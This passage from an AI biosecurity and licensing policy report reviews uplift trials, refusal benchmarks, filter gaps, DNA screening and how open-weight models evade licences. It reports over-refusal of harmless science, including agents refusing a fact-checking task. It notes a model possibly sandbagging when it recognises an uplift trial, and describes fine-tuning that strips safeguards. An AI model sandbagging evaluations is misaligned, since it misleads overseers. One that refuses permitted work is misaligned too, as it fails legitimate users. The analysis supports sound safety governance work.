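The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, from roughly −2 to +14 points, so the model may have made no difference or may have more than tripled the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from +3.5 to +8.5 points, but a laboratory trial with 2,000 people would be extremely expensive.

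Given this uncertainty, an authority should set a maximum uplift and require the top of the confidence interval to fall below it, which would give developers a reason to run larger trials. If it instead licensed any model whose trial showed no statistically significant uplift, a developer could improve its chances by running a small trial. The authority should also look at the ratio between the success rates with and without the model. A model that raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would add only 0.2 percentage points, but it would triple the number of successful attackers.

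### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, without instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

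The researchers let 76 people use the internet but blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a measured uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The method above gives a confidence interval of about −9 to +6 points, but that method is rough when so few people succeed.

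Other results suggested that AI might help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

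The trial probably rules out a very large effect of those models on beginners, but not a doubling of their success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also left out some of an attacker's hardest problems. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the steps into one project. On the other hand, more skilled users might have gained more from the AI, because the participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology. Many struggled to get accurate answers, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

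The trial's most important limitation is its age. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is poor evidence of what current models can do. It is still good evidence that a model's test scores can greatly overstate how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory.

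### Newer models and the developers' thresholds

A later trial by Anthropic points to a larger effect. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which a control group scored 0.27 on average and people using the model as an agent scored 0.68. The work of people with Mythos Preview was better but still unreliable, with an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hong and colleagues, because partial marks are easier to earn than a finished laboratory result.

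Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines the company's two thresholds for weapons risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

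Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution, because it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed that line. It has judged each of them to be below CB-2, though not comfortably. In June, it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also placed that model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said the model still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

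Mythos 5.2's results in November showed uneven progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to work on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would cross it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

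*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence for it. The company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons, and it disclosed no independent check of its finding. A licensing authority could quite easily require a check by an outside assessor with access to the unpublished results, but it would have more trouble finding enough experts.

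*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may perform below its ability if it recognises an uplift trial, which could explain a dip in Opus 4.6's results. The paper finds the evidence on biological uplift ambiguous, with gains at some stages of the work but not others.

Each developer also sets its own threshold for dangerous capability. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model meets Amazon's threshold only if a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon with its instruction. This is harder to meet than CB-1, which requires only significant help. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and report opposite results, so a licensing authority would need one definition for all developers.

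For hosted models, though, the authority may not need to determine whether each model crosses the threshold for higher risk. Anthropic says the question matters less once the protections for that risk are in place. An authority could require those protections for every hosted frontier model and focus its testing on whether they work. It could not do this for an open-weight model, because users can run the model without them. Measuring uplift therefore matters most for open-weight models, which the authority has little control over after release.

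### What a licence could demand of a hosted model

Anthropic's list of protections is a reasonable starting point for licence conditions. It includes filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, quick responses to new ones, and security against theft of the weights.

The best comparison of how well models refuse comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 biology questions, of which a public model should refuse 398 and answer 144. Many of the 144 deal with harmless aspects of sensitive subjects. The researchers asked each of the 52 models every question ten times.

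| Model | Form | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Hosted | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% | about 98–100% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

A hosted model can refuse most plain requests, but even the four models that refused most often answered up to 83% of the questions on one of the highest-risk topics. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic. A high overall score can hide a failure like this, so an authority would need a pass mark for each dangerous topic, as it would for CSAM. Some questions were indirect or set in a research scenario, but the researchers never followed up a refusal, so the test gives little evidence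 of how models would respond to a persistent attacker.

A test result can go out of date within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November. The Gemini and Grok changes came mainly from safeguards around the model, which a company can alter without releasing a new version. A single test before release would miss such changes, so the licensing authority would need to run unannounced tests afterwards.

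A licensing body would also have to check that the filters were running wherever the model could be used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. An inspector would have needed the company's internal records to discover this, because questions sent through the public service would not have revealed it.

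Monitoring can find misuse that a single refusal would not. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In one case, WDBO notes, a scientist asked for help making a virus more harmful. The cases show that monitoring can work, but nobody can tell how many similar users it missed, and the blocked scientists might have turned to another model.

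### The cost to legitimate science

Because attacks are rare, almost everyone a biology filter stops is harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations about biology in a month, and ten of them concern a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly stops 1% of the others would interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 false alarms for each real case. These figures are invented, but even a very accurate filter has this problem when dangerous conversations are this rare.

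Safeguards on real services have substantially hindered legitimate users. Anthropic said in June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and pass them to a less capable model, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which include vaccine research and the study of poisons.

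While writing his review of biosecurity testing, Turner asked AI agents to check his facts and citations, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the work by hand. A filter may not reliably distinguish a researcher trying to prevent biological attacks from an attacker, because both ask about the same subjects.

Companies can reduce wrongful refusals without giving up much protection. SecureBio found that between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless questions Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. But it was still turning away more than four in ten harmless questions. A licence should therefore set a maximum for wrongful refusals as well as a minimum for correct ones, as China's filing standard does.

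Vetted access is the other remedy. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-sciences model. Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about research with both medical value and potential for misuse, but would keep the narrowest and most dangerous topics closed to nearly everyone.

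Large universities can complete an application more easily than students, small companies or laboratories in poorer countries. An authority could help by running a shared register of approved researchers, so that scientists need not prove the same facts to every AI company. However, approval cannot replace monitoring, since the people in Anthropic's five cases were scientists.

### What evaluators have found in open-weight models

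Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the worst an attacker could do with the published weights. Its researchers fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyber tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger.

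OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

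The method was sound for its time, because a leading company used its skill to modify the model as an attacker might and then tested the result. Comparing the model with other open-weight models is a weaker basis for a licence. If each release may add one percentage point of uplift over the best earlier open-weight model, ten releases that all pass can add ten points in total. An authority should compare each new model with what people could do without any AI, and limit the total uplift.

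By mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese and far more capable than earlier ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American models.

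That finding concerns how willing the model is to answer. CAISI's biology test did not check whether the answers were accurate, and CAISI did not test a version modified to remove its refusals. CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. A joint British and American assessment in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), examined another leading Chinese model, but it covered cyberattacks and not biology.

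American developers publish weights too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company's first open-weight model, released in November, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on average across several kinds of harm and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Good refusals may stop a casual user, and they make the model safer for customers of a business that runs it unaltered.

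Marshall and colleagues measured how easily someone could get round one company's refusals by trying other models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. This is strong evidence that stricter refusals in hosted models do not keep such answers out of reach, but weaker evidence of danger, because the researchers counted any substantive answer, whether or not it was correct or useful. An attacker who moves from a strong hosted model to a weaker open-weight one may get more answers, but of lower quality.

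GLM-5.2's general capability suggests that anyone can now download a model stronger than those used in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so the trial's reassuring main result may no longer hold even for open-weight models. An authority would learn much more from a new laboratory trial with a current open-weight model, fine-tuned as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, than from another count of refusals. Until someone runs that trial, an authority can say with some confidence that a licence makes hosted models less helpful to attackers, but not how much that reduces the risk of an attack.

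### Screening DNA orders

Some controls, such as screening DNA orders, apply whether an attacker got advice from a hosted service or from a private copy of an open-weight model. Many biological projects need custom-made DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the sequence causes concern, staff ask why the customer needs it, and they can refuse the order or alert the authorities.

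Screening DNA orders is still voluntary for much of the industry. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, have agreed to screen. The group has long estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, so an attacker would look for a supplier in the other 20%. A 2024 White House framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In September 2026, Gounder, a doctor who writes about public health, still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American biosecurity.

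AI can also make the screening itself less reliable. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Screening companies will need to keep updating their tools as design software improves. Marshall and colleagues include advice on evading screening among the topics that every model should refuse, and a model licence could support this physical control by requiring that refusal.

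A screening law would have to cover laboratory machines that make DNA as well as companies that sell it by post. It would not stop someone who obtained a natural organism, and it would do nothing about chemical weapons, which governments try to prevent by controlling the ingredients. Still, a government that wants to reduce biological risk would probably gain more from making DNA screening compulsory than from raising hosted models' refusal rate from 95% to 99%. The extra refusals would inconvenience many scientists and have no effect on open-weight models, while screening would affect far fewer orders and cover users of both hosted and open-weight models.

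## How open-weight models escape a licence

The authority enforces a licence on a hosted model through the company that runs it. Once a developer publishes the weights, the authority loses control in stages, and different licence conditions fail at each stage. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI assessed in the summer of 2026, is a useful example because the assessors took it through several of these stages.

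### From publication to modification

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. An authority can stop a model completely only before publication, while one company holds the weights, and only if it can enforce its rules against that company. Z.ai is Chinese, so an American scheme could not have made it wait for approval, and China's filing rule does not cover weights that a developer uploads to a foreign site.

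Identity checks also fail once a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can vet everyone who asks for the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, but not people who get a copy from somebody else.

Licence conditions on updates and withdrawal stop working once people have copied a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists as a benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model people depend on. A hospital that has built software around a model has good reason to value this. But for the same reason, an authority cannot make anyone install a safer version or stop using the old one.

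A developer's filters and monitoring fail when someone else runs the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and ran it on cloud servers instead of through the service of its developer, Z.ai. It cautioned that tests through the services of Z.ai or other companies might give different results, especially for safeguards. An authority that approved one company's service would therefore learn little about another's, even if both ran the same model.

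A company abroad can also run the model and sell access over the internet. It may install filters and keep records, but a domestic authority cannot inspect them. Buying this access is probably the easiest way round a licence for someone without technical skills, because it requires only a web browser and a means of payment.

Finally, people who hold a model's weights can modify it to remove its trained refusals. The authority's test results then no longer apply to the model in use, and the altered copy can circulate under an unregistered name.

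Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest open-weight model did not refuse any of the institute's cyber tasks.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

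A licence could still partly constrain a downloaded model if developers could build in a safeguard that survived modification. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are adjusted slightly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added late in training have struggled to last more than a few dozen steps.

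Their alternative was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Software searched every training document for terms associated with biological threats, then either removed all the documents it flagged or passed them to a small AI classifier for a second check. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents, and running the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

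The researchers trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best existing defences lasted. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

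Filtering also survived fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid the main rival method. Businesses often fine-tune models for innocent reasons, so a safeguard they can undo by accident would be a poor basis for a licence.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the request or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence helped, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. They point out that the model may add little when the user has already found the information.

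They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. A model of that size might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science in its training data.

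Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than other kinds, because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is in specialised documents that a developer can leave out. Skill at cyberattacks builds on skill at programming, which developers want their models to have. An image model can produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

Later research gives little reason to trust developers' claims about the durability of their defences. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. It notes that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside teams find that the best defences last only several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title.

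An authority could reasonably require developers to filter a model's training data as a condition for publishing its weights, since filtering costs little and its effects remain after the model is downloaded. The authority should not treat a model as safe just because its training data was filtered, and it should count only the resistance to tampering that an independent team has confirmed.

### Why terms of use are a weak substitute

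Developers also try to control published weights through terms of use that forbid harmful purposes. Companies have presented these terms to governments as a safeguard. In 2024 Meta told a US agency that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. The agency's report then raised the possibility of requiring government approval of such terms before developers could publish weights.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers could enforce their terms in court. Copyright would be the strongest basis, because it can bind people who never agreed to the terms. But in the United States, copyright protects only what a human author created. The developer chooses the data and the training method, while an automatic process sets the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Copyright also excludes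 procedures and methods of operation, which is arguably all that weights are.

Copyright protects the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though hardly anyone can read them. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights do not qualify on the same basis, because a program's ones and zeros are a translation of code that a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original. A developer could also claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, but it usually does not own that data and gathers it largely automatically.

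Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the terms. Someone who gets the file from a friend or another website may never have accepted them. Even when someone has, a US court might hold that federal copyright law overrides the contract, because the developer is using the contract to control material that copyright doesn't protect.

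Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had gone to court for a penalty or an injunction over its terms. Some had suspended accounts, but that does not stop someone running a downloaded model. Many leading open-weight models have licences that do not restrict use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 as "unrestricted", while Google's Gemma 4 has restrictions.

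Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should decide which uses to ban, partly because private terms can also deter honest research and protect companies from competition. A public licence would avoid the copyright question because it would be binding by statute, but the authority would still have to find the person running the model.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

How much an escaped model matters depends on what it can do. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests. The gap on that index was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a longer lag for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that the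 lag also depended on whether the test questions were public.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
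| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Private tests are probably more reliable than public ones, because a developer can tune a model to public questions, or the answers can end up in its training data. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had created and kept private.

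The table shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly between the two dates, while AISI's estimate for cyber skills was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and then fell. The groups use different tests, and one strong release can move an estimate by months.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American and European companies publish capable ones too. Mistral, which is based in Paris, released the weights of Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. A licensing authority in Europe or the United States could regulate both developers, but stronger models would still be available from Chinese companies outside its jurisdiction.

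### Did a Chinese open-weight model match Mythos?

In June 2026, reports circulated that an open-weight model had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos models at cybersecurity. One source of these reports was *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), a post by the security software company Semgrep. It reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding one type of bug, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32%. Claude Code was running Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, rather than a Mythos model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concluded that month that the evidence supported only a narrow claim about help with security analysis.

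CAISI's official results contradict the broader claim. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 39.3% and 65.6%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 also trailed in July, scoring 32.2% overall in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

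By December the claim had become true of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that it was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated corporate networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts for these small differences to show a Chinese lead.

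The networks had no human defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. Kimi had therefore caught up with the leading hosted models of June but not those of December. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

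In June, the US government thought Mythos 5 was too dangerous for any foreign national to access. By the end of the year, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these tests, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

### Why hardware matters more for some misuse

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The minimum is easy to calculate:

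memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, and operators can compress that to one with little loss, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. The table compares three models with Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. Running a model takes more memory than storing its parameters, because its working calculations also take up space.

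| Model | Parameters | Bytes each | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (images) | About 1 billion | 2 | About 2 GB | One graphics card in a gaming computer |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | Eight H200 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1 | 2,800 GB | Twenty H200 chips |

Someone who wants to make illegal images can therefore use a computer they already have at home, leaving no customer record with an AI company. An older model is enough, because this kind of misuse only requires convincing pictures, which open-weight models could make years ago.

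An offender planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon has more reason to want the newest and largest model. Few individuals own twenty data-centre chips, but they can rent them. At an assumed $3 an hour each, twenty chips would cost $60 an hour, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. Buying access from a company that already runs the model for many customers would be cheaper still. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older Claude models that performed similarly.

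So cost does little to prevent either kind of misuse. But running a very large model usually involves a cloud provider or hosting company, which has customer records and could refuse service, while a small image model can be run without one.

That difference may shrink. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, an ability that first needs a rented data centre will be available on home computers roughly a year later.

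### What a delay is worth

The delay argument for licensing is that if open-weight models reach each new ability some months after hosted ones, a licence on hosted models can keep that ability behind safeguards in the meantime. Open-weight models with the same ability will still escape the licence eventually, so the strength of the argument depends on how useful the delay is. AISI similarly describes the gap as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare.

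If open-weight models are five months behind the best hosted ones, a licence on hosted models delays attackers' access to each new ability by about five months, however many years it has been in force. If a future hosted model could reliably guide a beginner through making a weapon, anyone could download an open-weight model with that ability about five months later. The licence would then no longer keep the ability from people willing to switch models.

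A slow licensing process could use up part of the time defenders have before an open-weight equivalent of a hosted model appears. Suppose the equivalent appears *L* months after the hosted model is ready, and the authority takes *r* months to review the hosted model. If nobody may use the model during the review, defenders have only *L* − *r* months with it. With a five-month lag and a one-month review, they lose a fifth of their time. If trusted defenders get access during the review, they keep all five months. Early access for trusted defenders is therefore worth writing into a licensing law.

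A licence might also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger hosted models, a practice called distillation. If open-weight developers rely heavily on it, identity checks and monitoring could slow them. But no one has shown how much of their progress comes from distillation, so an authority should not count on the extra time.

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the delay before the open-weight model arrives to find and repair flaws in their own software with the best hosted models. The benefit depends on how quickly repairs reach users. As a hypothetical example, organisations that fix half of their remaining flaws every month will have fixed 97% after five months (1 − 0.5⁵), when the open-weight model arrives, while those that take five months to fix half will have fixed only 50%. The same delay could therefore protect a hospital much less than a software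 company.

A published fix can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Software companies could use the delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers.

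Open-weight models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls that argument overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, since most hospitals, unlike Hugging Face, don't employ AI engineers.

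For biological weapons, five months is enough to update the software that screens DNA orders, but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine or, usually, to pass a law. Governments would therefore have to begin most biological defences before a hosted model reached the dangerous ability. The lag is also less certain for biology, because AISI warns that its estimates apply only to cyber skills.

For image generators the delay is already over, and a licence has to justify itself by what it does to the services people use.

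Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain the abilities of the leading hosted models of December 2026, according to Martin. It has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI to defend themselves, which they can do without waiting for a licensing law.

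## Controls that can still reach open-weight models

A government can require developers to get permission before they publish a model's weights. It can also impose duties on intermediaries, the businesses that people use to find, run and sell open-weight models. Refusing permission can keep a model out of circulation altogether, but only if the government has power over its developer. Duties on intermediaries also affect foreign models, but not people who can manage without an intermediary.

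### Permission to publish weights

Under a permission duty, a developer would keep the weights on secure servers until the licensing authority had tested them, both without outer filters and after fine-tuning. The authority could then allow publication, refuse it, or allow it in stages. In a staged release, the developer might offer the model through its own service for six months, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if no serious problems had emerged. The weights could leak during the research stage, as LLaMA's did.

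The case for stages is that an authority can reverse a refusal but not a publication. Let *B* be what the public loses if the weights come out six months later, *p* the chance that hosted use in those months reveals a danger that would have justified refusal, and *H* the harm the published weights would then have done. Waiting is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *B*.

To use invented figures, if the delay costs $200 million and the harm, *H*, would be $10 billion, waiting is worthwhile when the chance is above 2%. But *H* includes only harm that people could not have done with another model. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, *H* is close to zero, and the delay costs $200 million while preventing almost no harm. The authority would therefore have to keep testing other countries' open-weight models as well as the models it licensed.

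### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight releases?

The draft SAFE AI Act does not appear to ban open-weight releases outright, although critics said in December 2026 that it would end them in the United States. The testing, safety standards and blocking power that Hashim and colleagues describe apply to frontier models in general, not specifically to open-weight ones. Developers could presumably still publish smaller models.

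The charge could still prove right for the most capable models, depending on how the regulator writes the standards. Nobody who published weights could meet a standard that required developers to monitor users or close accounts. A standard could instead limit how much a model helps an attacker who has modified it. Some developers could meet that standard, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

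The bill's rule on liability to third parties might discourage publication more than the testing would. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use and charge customers enough to cover the risk, but a company that gives the weights away can do neither, and a single large claim could cost it more than the release ever earned. The effect would depend largely on whether a copy altered by someone else still counted as the developer's model.

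The bill's sponsors had described it in narrower terms on 19 November, before the critics made their charge. Jacobs called the emergency power "targeted", and Maloy said companies should be able to show they had "done their homework" before a system went into wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text. The sponsors did not mention open weights in their announcement, so they did not address the critics' charge. They could settle most of the dispute by defining whether publishing weights counts as deployment, and by ending the developer's liability for copies that others have substantially changed.

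During the 18 months before most of the bill's measures start, the government could stop a dangerous open-weight release only by issuing an emergency order before the upload. Officials who feared acting too late might use the power on weak evidence.

### What the public would lose

Researchers need weights for work that a hosted service does not allow, such as examining a model's internal calculations or retraining it to see what changes. With the weights, they can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may alter or retire a hosted one. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper written to influence the law while it was still a draft, calls reproducibility and transparency instrumental to safe and accountable AI. Open weights also help with safety testing. For example, CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and assess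 it under conditions it chose.

EleutherAI also argues that open development lets new and smaller companies compete. This is partly because any hosting company can run published weights, so hosts have to compete on price. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, decides who may sell access to it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competition from Chinese models that customers can adapt and run themselves.

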